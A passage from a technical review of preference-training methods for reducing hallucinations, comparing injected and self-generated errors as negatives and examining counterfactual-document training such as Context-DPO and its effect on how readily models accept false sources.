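| None | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Lower 2014 | 0.604 | 0.392 | 0.004 |
| Lower 2018 | 0.796 | 0.190 | 0.013 |
| Raise 2019 and lower 2014 | 0.806 | 0.193 | 0.002 |
| Raise 2019 and lower 2018 | 0.914 | 0.080 | 0.006 |

Lowering the probability of 2014 does almost nothing to correct the summarizer's actual error, which is writing 2018. A pair with 2014 as the error still helps, but nearly all of the benefit comes from raising the probability of the correct year, 2019, which ordinary training on the correct summary would also do. The chance of a wrong year falls to 0.19 with this pair and to 0.09 with a pair that uses 2018 as the error.

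In a real model, changing one text's score also changes others, so pushing down an improbable text can have side effects. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which probability moves to outputs that were already likely. The effect is stronger when the rejected text is improbable. If the most likely continuation is false, squeezing could make that error more common. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the effect to "easy negatives". The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ shrinks for pairs containing these negatives, but often not enough to suppress a large, noisy gradient from the rejected text.

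The rejected response may also matter less than the chosen one. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO loss. On examples similar to the training data, raising the likelihood of chosen responses accounted for most of the effect. Lowering the likelihood of rejected responses had a clearer effect on unfamiliar examples, later in training.

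### Likely and unlikely errors in scientific summaries

In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether errors a model is likely to make are better negatives. They trained PRIMERA, a summarizer for long documents, on hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. The documents averaged about 3,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the reference summaries about 200 to 400.

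For each training document, the researchers made 66 candidate summaries. Six were correct: the reference and five paraphrases by GPT-3. The other 60 were corrupted versions of the reference. In 20 of these, a language model refilled a quarter or three-quarters of the noun phrases. In the other 40, a program swapped half or all of the scientific terms and numbers to create intrinsic or extrinsic errors.

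Only four candidates fitted in the graphics card's memory, so the researchers selected two correct and two corrupted summaries per document. They trained on these with a contrastive loss much like CLIFF's and varied only the method of selection. "Hard" sets combined the corrupted summaries to which PRIMERA assigned the highest probability with the correct ones to which it assigned the lowest. "Easy" sets combined the least probable corrupted summaries with the most probable correct ones.

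The table shows how much faithfulness improved over ordinary fine-tuning, in standard deviations. The score combines three automatic measures of agreement with the source.

| Selection | Clinical | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| Least varied wording | 0.315 | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.170 |
| Smallest gap in faithfulness | 0.297 | 0.112 | 0.039 | 0.149 |
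| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Most varied wording | 0.290 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.121 |
| Largest gap in faithfulness | 0.313 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.114 |
| Easy | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |

Hard sets had the best average and easy sets the worst. Adams and colleagues also calculated the likelihood gap, which is how much more likelihood PRIMERA assigned to the correct summaries than to the corrupted ones before this training. On the chemistry papers, the gap's correlation with the final faithfulness score was −0.91, so a smaller gap went with a more faithful model.

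The advantage of hard sets depends heavily on the chemistry papers, though. On clinical records, hard and easy sets did equally well, and on biomedical papers random selection beat both. The correlation is based on only nine selection methods. Hard sets also used correct summaries that were less probable, so the errors may not explain the whole difference. Adams and colleagues claim only to have identified trends, not causes. The experiment supports using likely errors, but it does not compare injected errors with natural ones, because all the corrupted summaries contained injected errors.

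Chemists then checked abstracts for 25 papers and found an average of 1.90 errors per abstract after training on hard sets, compared with 3.24 after ordinary fine-tuning. Intrinsic errors fell from 2.00 to 1.10 and extrinsic ones from 1.24 to 0.81. The training helped, but the chemists did not rate a model trained on easy sets, so we can't tell from their ratings whether likely errors were the reason.

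The more faithful abstracts were slightly less relevant. Chemists ranked three systems from 1 (most relevant) to 3, and the average rank worsened from 2.04 to 2.12, a total of two places over 25 papers. The automatic relevance score, which measures similarity to the reference, fell by an average of 0.067 standard deviations across all selection methods. With hard sets, it fell by 0.050 on average but by 0.233 on the chemistry papers.

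Adams and colleagues reduced this conflict by training on uncorrupted summaries that PRIMERA and another model wrote. They ranked these by relevance and selected sets in which the more relevant summaries also tended to be more faithful. Relevance rose by 0.049 and faithfulness by 0.151, close to the gain from hard sets. Natural errors can therefore work nearly as well as the best injected ones, although this experiment used a different loss and most of its gain came from the clinical records.

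### How difficult should a negative be?

An injected error is more useful if it fits its context. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model corrupt its own image descriptions. The model replaces a fifth of the sentences, usually later ones, because hallucinations are more common there. It writes each new sentence without access to the image, describing an object that often appears with those already mentioned, such as a chair in a room with a couch. The original description becomes the preferred example in training.

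The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, and measured how many of its descriptions mentioned objects that were not in the image:

| Rejected descriptions | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0% |
| New sentence about a related object | 38.1% |
| New sentence about a random object | 44.4% |
| One word replaced with a related object | 49.6% |
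| New sentence with no object specified | 66.7% |

Replacing a single word barely helped. Lu and colleagues explain that the new word often clashes with the rest of the sentence, so the mistake is too obvious to teach the model much. Specifying no object made hallucination worse, probably because many of the new sentences were not false. Even the best version can produce mislabeled pairs, because the method checks only that the new object is absent from the description, and the object may still be in the image.

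Replacing fewer sentences made the rejected descriptions more probable under the model and gave better results on a general benchmark after a single round of training. Over three rounds, the best results came from replacing 60% of the sentences in the first round, 40% in the second and 20% in the third. TrueBrief also found slightly better results with mild corruption than with heavy corruption.

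The difference between the two texts can also be too small. Yuan and colleagues grouped pairs of biographies by how much their shares of correct claims differed, then trained Llama 2 on equal numbers of pairs from each group. On tasks other than biographies, pairs with a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points worked better than pairs with a smaller or larger gap. When the gap is small, a few verifier mistakes can reverse which text is ranked as more accurate, while texts with a large gap may also differ in other ways. Adding more pairs did not reliably help, and accuracy on short questions fell as the number of pairs grew.

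### Carefully written errors for a detector

*Teaching with Lies* (Pandit, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) found that deliberately written errors worked better as negatives than errors from ordinary generation, but the models were learning to detect hallucinations rather than to avoid writing them. The two detectors, called HaluCheck, are based on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They were trained with DPO on 17,000 pairs from MedHallu and HaluEval, two collections of convincing false answers.

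The MiniCheck verifier estimated how well the context supported each false answer. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 0.25 and trained on the rest in order, from easiest to hardest to recognize. With this curriculum, the 3-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score of 0.759 on MedHallu and 0.753 on HaluEval, compared with 0.694 and 0.631 with random sampling.

For comparison, the researchers asked a language model the same kind of questions and used its failed answers as negatives. These are the results on MedHallu:

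| Detector | F1 | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, before training | 0.108 | 0.406 | 0.494 |
| 1B, failed answers | 0.622 | 0.494 | 0.491 |
| 1B, curated false answers | 0.664 | 0.511 | 0.527 |
| 3B, before training | 0.499 | 0.696 | 0.566 |
| 3B, failed answers | 0.691 | 0.772 | 0.717 |
| 3B, curated false answers | 0.729 | 0.845 | 0.782 |

The 1-billion-parameter detector's F1 score rose sixfold, but its accuracy stayed near chance. Judging by its scores, it caught about 95% of the hallucinations by flagging nearly every answer. If half the answers are false, a detector that flags every answer has an F1 score of 0.667 and an accuracy of 0.5. The larger detector did improve, though the paper gives its F1 score as 0.729 in this comparison and 0.759 elsewhere. The higher figure fits its precision and accuracy better.

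The comparison favors the curated answers because they resemble the test answers, which also come from MedHallu. Pandit and colleagues do not name the model that produced the failed answers, so these may not be the detector's own errors.

The result may also not apply to models that write summaries. A detector has to judge errors made by other models and by people, so it can learn from errors it would never make itself. A summarizer that gives the wrong date, 2014, a probability of 0.01 gains almost nothing from lowering it further, but a detector must still reject that date when another model writes it.

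### Why both texts should come from the same source

The most direct comparison with DPO uses short factual answers in Chinese. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built FactualBench, a set of about 181,000 questions. GPT-4 wrote the questions from an online encyclopedia, along with one correct answer and three wrong ones for each. For a question about when the first microwave quantum amplifier was made, the correct answer is 1954, and the wrong ones repeat the same sentence with 1958, 1960 or 1962, much like injected errors.

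The researchers also sampled eight answers per question from the model in training and had a verifier compare them with the correct answer. They used pairs from these and other sources to train Qwen2 (7 billion parameters) and Baichuan1. The last column shows the change in the average score across six benchmarks, including FactualBench:

| Model | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | FactualBench accuracy | Average change |
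|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | No preference training | – | 56.3% | – |
| Qwen2 | Its own | Its own | 58.8% | +2.2 |
| Qwen2 | Baichuan's | Baichuan's | 58.2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2 | GPT-4's | GPT-4's | 55.8% | −0.7 |
| Baichuan1 | No preference training | – | 48.2% | – |
| Baichuan1 | Its own | Its own | 58.3% | +5.0 |
| Baichuan1 | GPT-4's | GPT-4's | 49.1% | −1.4 |
| Baichuan1 | Its own, written with the source text | Its own | 18.2% | −13.7 |
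| Baichuan1 | GPT-4's | Its own | 5.4% | −21.6 |

Baichuan1's accuracy rose by 10 points when it was trained on its own answers, but by less than one point when it was trained on GPT-4's. This favors natural errors, but the chosen answers also changed, so the errors may not explain the whole difference. Baichuan's answers raised Qwen2's accuracy on FactualBench almost as much as Qwen2's own answers did, so errors from another model can work well, at least on similar questions.

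In the last two rows, the chosen answers were generally correct and the rejected ones were the model's own errors, yet Baichuan1's accuracy fell sharply. GPT-4's answers were concise, unlike Baichuan1's, so the model could reduce the loss by moving away from its usual style without learning which facts were right. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise drawing the chosen and rejected answers from the same distribution.

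*AIR* (2025) found a similar problem in general preference data. Performance dropped when all the chosen responses came from the model and all the rejected ones came from elsewhere, or the reverse. Mixing both sources on each side, in the same overall proportions, worked better. A small injected edit avoids this split between sources because the chosen and rejected texts are nearly identical.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that the chosen text must also be one that the model could plausibly write. The objective behind DPO penalizes departures from the reference model, and the penalty becomes enormous for a text that the reference model would almost never produce. The gradient can also shrink too soon. If the probability of a chosen text rises from $10^{-60}$ to $10^{-40}$ while the rejected text's stays the same,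 the margin becomes 46, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Training on the pair nearly stops, although the model still almost never writes the chosen text.

A model gives any long text a tiny probability, even one it wrote itself, so probability per token is a better guide than total probability. Yang and colleagues measured probability per token for 200 image descriptions that GPT-4V had heavily corrected, and found that ordinary DPO barely changed it.

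Their solution, OPA-DPO, makes the chosen texts more likely before DPO begins. The model describes an image, GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible, and the researchers fine-tune the model on these corrections and on reference descriptions. DPO then treats both as chosen texts and the model's original description as the rejected text. With 4,800 training examples, the shares of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucination were:

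| Training | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct descriptions | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO without that fine-tuning | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6% | 12.8% |

The combination worked much better than either step alone, though it also involved more training, and the descriptions covered slightly less of each image.

This experiment does not test injected errors, because the rejected texts were always the model's own. Yang and colleagues separately argue against injected errors because they do not originate in the model. When they retested POVID, which injects errors into reference descriptions, it reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object only from 55.7% to 50.7%. Lu and colleagues report a drop from 51.0% to 33.6% for the same method and benchmark, so such comparisons between published systems are unreliable.

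Research on other uses of preference tuning mostly favors the model's own outputs. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that these outputs help most when the best responses are far from what the model usually writes. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that they help mainly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as math. In *CroCo* (2026), which tuned models across languages, gains were at most 1.7 points when another model's data replaced the model's own. These studies replaced the chosen and rejected texts together, so they do not isolate the effect of the errors' source.

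### What a fair test on long answers would require

The closest comparison on long answers favors edited facts slightly, but it changes too many things at once. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *KnowTuning*, had GPT-3.5 split reference answers into atomic claims and make the claims false. The false claims formed the rejected answer, and a paraphrase of the original answer was the chosen one. Other rejected answers had missing or shuffled claims. The researchers compared this with Tian and colleagues' method of sampling and checking answers, using Llama 2. GPT-3.5 also graded the claims:

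| Model and questions | Sampled pairs: correct / incorrect claims | Share correct | KnowTuning: correct / incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, general | 11.25 / 1.92 | 85.4% | 14.40 / 2.36 | 85.9% |
| 7B, medical | 12.83 / 0.83 | 93.9% | 18.04 / 0.98 | 94.9% |
| 13B, general | 12.73 / 2.12 | 85.7% | 15.44 / 2.20 | 87.5% |
| 13B, medical | 13.02 / 1.01 | 92.8% | 19.01 / 1.11 | 94.5% |

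KnowTuning produced more correct claims in every case, but also slightly more incorrect ones. It adds a stage of training on difficult facts and a loss term for the chosen answers, and its pairs with missing claims encourage longer answers. The false claims do seem to contribute. When Lyu and colleagues removed the pairs containing them, GPT-4 judged the resulting answers less factual in 21.0% of comparisons and more factual in 8.5%. But the rejected answers were strings of separate claims while the chosen ones were rewritten prose, so the model could also have learned from the difference in style.

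A fair test would use the same prompts, chosen answers, number of pairs and loss throughout. The chosen answers would be the model's own, after people had confirmed that they were correct. Only the errors would differ, with the same number of false sentences in the same places:

| Training run | False sentences in the rejected answer |
|---|---|
| Own errors | Written by the model when it continued the answer from that point |
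| Likely injected errors | Written by an editor, with about the same probability under the model |
| Unlikely injected errors | Written by an editor, with a much lower probability |

It is feasible to collect a model's own errors and know where they occur. *HII-DPO* (2026) does this for image descriptions by finding pairs of the model's responses that are identical up to one sentence, where one response continues correctly and the other mentions an object that is not there. For a verifier, *EAVer* (2026) keeps the model's original output as the rejected text and changes only the mistaken verdict to make the preferred text. In long answers, an early error can affect what follows, so researchers who correct only that error would also need to check that the rest of the text still makes sense.

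After training, people and a verifier not used to make the pairs would count the correct and incorrect claims in answers to new prompts. If the difference in accuracy between two runs had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across prompts, 400 prompts would give a standard error of 1 point. Each run would also need repeating with several random seeds. If injected errors that the model was likely to make worked as well as its own errors, developers could choose errors by their probability instead of waiting for the model to make them.

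## Can altered documents teach a model to follow its sources?

Altered documents can teach a model to follow its sources, at least on short questions about a passage with one or a few replaced facts. There is much less evidence about ordinary documents. This training may also make models accept false documents more readily. Most of the experiments trained models of 13 billion parameters or fewer.

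### A false document and a true rejected answer

Here, the error is in the document rather than in the rejected text. The chosen answer repeats what the counterfactual document states. The rejected answer is the true one, which the model learned in earlier training, but it is unfaithful to the document.

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, build such pairs from facts written as triples of subject, relation and object:

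| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Original fact | (Kyiv, continent, Europe) |
| Altered fact | (Kyiv, continent, South America) |
| Altered passage, shortened | Kyiv, the capital of Ukraine, is in the northwestern part of South America. |
| Question | What continent is Kyiv located in? |
| Chosen answer | Kyiv is located in the continent of South America. |
| Rejected answer | Kyiv is located in the continent of Europe. |

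As with the Ebola article, only the altered version shows whether a model answers from the passage or from memory. Suppose a model uses the passage for half of the questions and its memory, which is always right, for the other half. It would score 100% with the original passages but 50% with altered ones.

The conflict also gives training an error to correct, because the model is likely to give the rejected answer when the passage has been altered. With the original passage, the rejected answer would have to be something like "South America", which the model would almost never write.

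Altering a document works only if the model knows the original fact, because otherwise the altered passage doesn't conflict with anything in the model's memory. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) therefore keeps a test question only if every model in the study can answer it without the conflicting passage.

### Replacing the answer throughout a passage

The method comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). It starts with a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer. If the answer is a name, date or number, a program replaces every occurrence of it in the passage, and the replacement becomes the new correct answer. In one example, the altered passage says the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, so the model should answer "Taiwan" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. The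 swap resembles those used to corrupt summaries, but it changes the source instead of the summary.

The replacement is usually a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. The researchers judged 84% of these replacements grammatical, compared with 98% of the original answers.

They measure reliance on memory with the memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses that give the original answer and $p_s$ is the share that give the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 30% of the time, the substitute 60% of the time and something else 10% of the time, the ratio is $0.30/0.90$, or 33%. The ratio leaves out the "something else" responses, so it can fall even if the model gives the substitute no more often.

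Longpre and colleagues trained and tested versions of T5, an older language model, on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with Wikipedia passages. For questions that the model had seen in training, or whose answers it had seen, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

They then added altered passages to the training data, increasing it by about a quarter, and trained the model on the new answers in the ordinary way, with no rejected texts. On new questions with familiar answers, the memorization ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for questions with unfamiliar answers, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on a separate set of news questions. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions, where memorized answers had probably helped.

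### Context-DPO

Context-DPO applies preference tuning to the same idea. Bi and colleagues first built ConFiQA, a set of 18,000 questions about counterfactual passages. They chose subjects from popular Wikipedia pages so that models would probably know the facts, and collected 30,295 triples across 41 relations, such as author, employer and capital. GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words for each subject, including the true fact. A program then replaced the triple's object, including its aliases and grammatical forms, with another of the same type.

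ConFiQA has three parts of 6,000 questions each:

- **Single-hop:** the question asks about one altered fact, as in the Kyiv example.
- **Multi-hop:** the question requires two to four connected facts, one of them altered. In one example, the passage gives the United States instead of India as the country of origin of the film *Gully Boy*. The question asks for that country's currency, so the answer is the US dollar.
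- **Multi-conflict:** every fact in the chain is altered. One passage makes the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and Željko Komšić the president of the United States. The question asks who leads Moore's country.

Templates turn the altered facts into the chosen answer and the original facts into the rejected one. The two answers therefore share a style, unlike many pairs in which a language model writes only the rejected text.

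The researchers trained four models with ordinary DPO. They also tested a prompt that attributes the passage to someone called Bob and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". Each cell shows the percentage of answers that followed the altered passage without denying it or mentioning the original answer, first for the untrained model, then with the opinion prompt, then after Context-DPO:

| Model | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Multi-conflict |
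|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 61.5 / 77.3 / 92.3 | 45.4 / 52.0 / 54.3 | 38.8 / 50.7 / 52.7 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 35.8 / 32.7 / 69.7 | 30.6 / 24.0 / 54.6 | 21.7 / 13.0 / 48.9 |
| Mistral (7B) | 39.3 / 60.3 / 78.6 | 21.7 / 33.0 / 48.7 | 14.1 / 26.7 / 46.7 |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 24.0 / 58.0 / 74.3 | 21.7 / 43.3 / 61.2 | 10.0 / 31.0 / 54.9 |

Bi and colleagues report average relative gains of 35% for Llama 2, 78% for Llama 3, 151% for Mistral and 280% for Qwen2. Qwen2's gain is so high partly because its multi-conflict score started at only 10%. The 78% for Llama 3 doesn't match the table, which shows a gain of about 100%.

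The improvement is clear on single-hop questions. On multi-hop questions, Llama 2 did only about 2 points better after training than with the opinion prompt. The share of its answers that came from memory fell from 26.8% to 11.3%, but the share that followed the passage rose by only 8.9 points. In this case, training suppressed the remembered answer more than it helped the model connect the facts in the passage.

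The gains also carried over to other data. On Natural Questions passages altered by Longpre and colleagues' method, the four models gave the substitute answer 51% to 61% of the time before training and 89% to 98% afterwards. With the opinion prompt alone, they gave it 78% to 87% of the time. In another test, the user states a false fact as an instruction, for example that Nissan is located in China, and asks a question that depends on it. With five worked examples in the prompt, training raised Mistral's accuracy from 58.4% to 82.3% and Llama 2's from 74.5% to 80.2%.

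These outside tests matter because Bi and colleagues do not describe how they separated ConFiQA's training questions from its test questions. A later comparison, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), is less encouraging about transfer. Context-DPO raised one model's scores steeply on three test sets that appear to be the parts of ConFiQA, in one case from 28.0 to 76.9. On another set, which appears to contain altered passages from the reading test SQuAD, the score barely changed, from 64.5 to 64.4.

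To check for side effects, Bi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, the multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. The share of questions on which a model preferred the single correct option changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 points, so the models could still recall facts without a document. Bi and colleagues conclude that the training does not harm the models' generative abilities, but this was their only test of other abilities, and it did not cover reasoning, long answers or false documents that a model should reject.

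### Rewarding the document's answer

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, use rewards instead of preference pairs. The model writes a response about an altered passage, and a program searches it for the two competing answers:

| The response contains | Reward |
|---|---|
| The substitute answer only | Positive |
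| The original answer, with or without the substitute | Negative |
| Neither answer | Negative |

Further penalties discourage endless repetition and drift from the starting model. The training data include both original and altered passages, a useful precaution because a model trained only on altered passages could learn to prefer whichever answer seems false.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces sometimes. After training, a 1.3-billion-parameter chat model gave the substitute answer only 24.0% of the time, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models gave it 94.9% and 94.4% of the time.

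The table compares this method with supervised fine-tuning on the substitute answers. The altered-passage test includes only questions that the model could originally answer from memory, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell shows the score before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning:

| Model (7B) | Substitute answer given | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
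| Llama 2 | 10.2% / 92.3% / 82.9% | 13.2% / 10.3% / 11.7% |
| Vicuna | 48.8% / 93.1% / 91.2% | 19.2% / 13.0% / 18.4% |
| Llama 2 chat | 46.0% / 92.4% / 94.9% | 21.7% / 14.1% / 17.1% |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both worked on altered passages, but both lowered mathematics scores. Reinforcement learning lowered them less, and the model still answered in its usual full sentences, while the fine-tuned chat model gave bare answers. The gains did not always transfer to StrategyQA questions with more coherent false evidence, where reinforcement learning raised Vicuna's accuracy from 67.0% to 77.1% but lowered Llama 2 chat's from 73.5% to 64.9%.

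The success of fine-tuning here conflicts with the Context-DPO results, in which fine-tuning on the chosen answers changed the share of passage-following answers by at most 2.1 points. *SFAD* (2026) also found that fine-tuned models still relied heavily on memory in 200 examples of conflict, while models trained with DPO relied on it much less. But Longpre and colleagues nearly eliminated memorized answers without any rejected texts, so rejected answers may help but are not always necessary. The fine-tuning in the Context-DPO study may have been too light, since it barely changed the models on any measure.

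*SI-FACT* (2025), a contrastive method, raised the share of answers that followed conflicting context from 57.3% to 76.0% on a set of reasoning questions. The best alternative reached 69.8%.

Training isn't the only option, either. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, leave the model unchanged and compute its next-word scores twice, with the document ($z_{\text{doc}}$) and without it ($z_{\text{none}}$). They then combine the two:

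$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{doc}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{none}}$$

This method favors words that the document makes more likely. The weight $\alpha$ is larger where the document and the model's memory seem to conflict. On altered Natural Questions passages, Llama 3 (8B) followed the document 70.2% of the time with ordinary generation and 88.2% with this method. Without any intervention, the newer Qwen3-8B followed altered documents only 75% to 78% of the time, so small models still have this problem.

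### A larger dataset with no trained model

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides far more training material but reports no model trained or evaluated on it. Its 99,094 examples come from SQuAD and TriviaQA. A tagger finds the answer in the passage, and a program replaces it with an entity of the same type from a bank of 76,953. The program rejects a replacement that already appears in the passage, since the question might then have two plausible answers.

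About 57% of the original questions produced a usable example. Most of the others failed because the tagger did not recognize the answer as a name, date or number, so the dataset contains few explanations, causes or other descriptive answers.

Ju and colleagues report that all 200 audited examples passed four automatic checks. The checks test, for example, whether the new entity is present and the old one is gone, but not whether the passage makes sense. One published example replaces "Chicago" with "Amritsar", so the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and the Chicago White Sox become the Amritsar White Sox. Another gives "Sri Lanka" as the faithful answer, although the passage shown still names the Maldives. If that is not a misprint, training on it would teach a model to contradict its source.

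ConFiQA has similar faults. In the altered passage about *Gully Boy*, "Set in the streets of Mumbai" became "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", presumably because the program mistook "in" for India's country code. Another passage credits the music of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to Dan Romer but later praises "Williams' music". A careful reader could reasonably doubt these passages, but training counts doubt as an error. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) also notes that swaps can damage grammar, which may lower scores for reasons unrelated to memory.

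Language models can write cleaner passages. *COFFEQA* (2026) uses one to rewrite the passage to support a new answer, including any wording that depends on the old one. Its prompt asks the model to leave everything else unchanged, so a clue such as "Illinois" could remain. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) instead has GPT-4o invent a false answer and write a whole reference to support it. A fresh GPT-4o session then checks that the reference leads to that answer. This produced about 29,000 examples for only $77.83. The quality of the passages may also affect training. In the *SFAD* experiments, DPO on a newer dataset called ConFide worked better than DPO on ConFiQA on every measure.

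### How real conflicts differ

An altered passage usually gives one clear answer, and training always rewards that answer. Real conflicts are less tidy:

- An outdated document may name a former chief executive when the model knows the current one.
- A partial document may report a drug's benefits but omit the warning that the model remembers.
- Two retrieved documents may contradict each other, so that following one means rejecting the other.

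The rule "follow the document" is wrong in the first case, incomplete in the second and useless in the third. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests models on contradictory sources by giving them both text and facts from a database. Qwen3-8B scored 86.0 out of 100 when the sources supported the right answer, 76.2 when the text contained conflicting evidence, and 21.9 when the database facts did. Training on a single altered passage doesn't teach a model which of two sources deserves more trust.

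A model can also succeed without understanding the passage. The Kyiv passage mentions only one continent, so a model could answer correctly by copying it. Longpre and colleagues give an example in which such copying fails. The question is how many farmers there are in the United States, and the altered passage gives the number as "1000 sq metres". The model answered 757,900, the number of agricultural workers.

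Multi-hop questions make this shortcut harder to use because the passages contain more entities. A more direct test would be to add a sentence such as "Her brother moved to Africa" to a passage about a woman who lives in South America, then ask where each person lives. A model that copies any continent from the passage would often mix up the two answers.

Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extensively tested Context-DPO in typical retrieval systems. Summaries and long answers pose another problem, because a model must follow many facts at once and the question does not show which fact was altered.

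### Does this training make models credulous?

A model trained to accept false passages may also accept them in use. In one example from the Context-DPO study, Llama 3 received a passage that attributes *The Silmarillion* to Hikaru Nakamura. Before Context-DPO training, it answered that J.R.R. Tolkien wrote the book, "not Hikaru Nakamura". After training, it named Nakamura without objecting. Another trained model said that Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, worked for the United Nations.

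Models are vulnerable to false documents even without such training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models on health questions and found that helpful documents improved their answers and harmful ones made them worse. When the researchers wrote documents specifically to support a false answer, agreement with the truth often fell to almost zero. Training a model to trust documents more could make it more vulnerable, though the study did not test that.

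Whether a model should follow a document depends on where the document comes from. Suppose a document and the model's memory disagree on 100 questions. If the document is a company's current price list, following it might give 90 correct answers, and trusting memory the other 10. If an attacker planted the document, the numbers could be reversed. Yu and colleagues therefore describe FIDES as a way to follow evidence, and warn that it can also follow evidence that is wrong or maliciously edited.

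One defense of training on altered documents is that it does not damage ordinary use. Researchers can test this by checking whether the model still answers correctly when its documents are true. Longpre and colleagues found better accuracy on unfamiliar questions with unaltered passages, which supports this defense. But such tests contain no false documents, so they cannot measure how readily the model accepts what false documents say. TruthfulQA cannot measure this either, because it provides no documents.

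Developers can also teach a model to abstain when evidence is missing. If they delete the location from the Kyiv passage, the chosen answer could say that the passage does not give the location, and the rejected answer could name either continent. This discourages guessing but does little against a planted document, because that document supplies an answer. The reward in *Trustworthy Alignment* would discourage abstention, because it penalizes every response that contains neither answer.

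*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also weighs the model's memory against the document, but with prompts instead of training. The model first lists facts relevant to the question from memory. A similarity search then finds the parts of the document closest to those facts, and the model compares them with the facts before answering.

Their study also shows why simply suppressing memory can disappoint. They separate errors in which the model insists on what it remembers from errors in which it uses the document but picks the wrong information:

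| Method | MuSiQue: memory / misreading | SQuAD: memory / misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the document | 13.6% / 5.2% | 16.4% / 7.1% |
| Prompts to follow the document | 9.0% / 6.4% | 9.0% / 14.1% |
| Changes to word probabilities | 7.3% / 14.3% | 9.0% / 16.4% |

On SQuAD, prompting lowered the total error rate only from 23.5% to 23.1%, and changing the word probabilities raised it to 25.4%. FaithfulRAG reduced both types of error. With Llama 3.1 (8B), it raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.3% on altered SQuAD passages and from 95.2% to 96.6% on unaltered ones. However, the tests on altered passages count the document's answer as correct, so they show that the method helps models use a conflicting document, but not that it helps them reject a false one.

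*FutureBench* (2026) includes prompts that offer a wider choice: the model may trust the context, rely on its own knowledge, or reply that neither is sufficient. Training can aim for a similar choice. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, add a small control to each feed-forward layer, a part of the network that stores much of its factual knowledge. The control multiplies the layer's output by

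$$\alpha = 2\,\sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the model's internal state at that point, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. A lower value weakens the layer's contribution and a higher value strengthens it. Reinforcement learning adjusts only these controls, with a reward for matching the reference answer.

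Li and colleagues tested SPARK on cases where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, and on the reverse. Its average score on each kind of case matched or beat that of the strongest alternative with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Testing both kinds is more relevant to credulity than always rewarding agreement with the document, but a model that matches the best alternative could still accept many false passages. SPARK also improved Qwen3-8B's exact-match score on ConFiQA, from 27.2% to 28.6% on single-hop questions and from 21.3% to 30.3% on multi-hop ones. On general knowledge, Qwen3-1.7B lost 1.2 points with SPARK, compared with 5.1 after full fine-tuning.

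*Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) fine-tuned models to cope with inappropriate material in their context, and found that simple factual distortions were the easiest kind to correct. Models can therefore learn some resistance to false passages. But none of these studies measures how often a model trained to follow altered documents accepts false ones that it would have rejected before that training.

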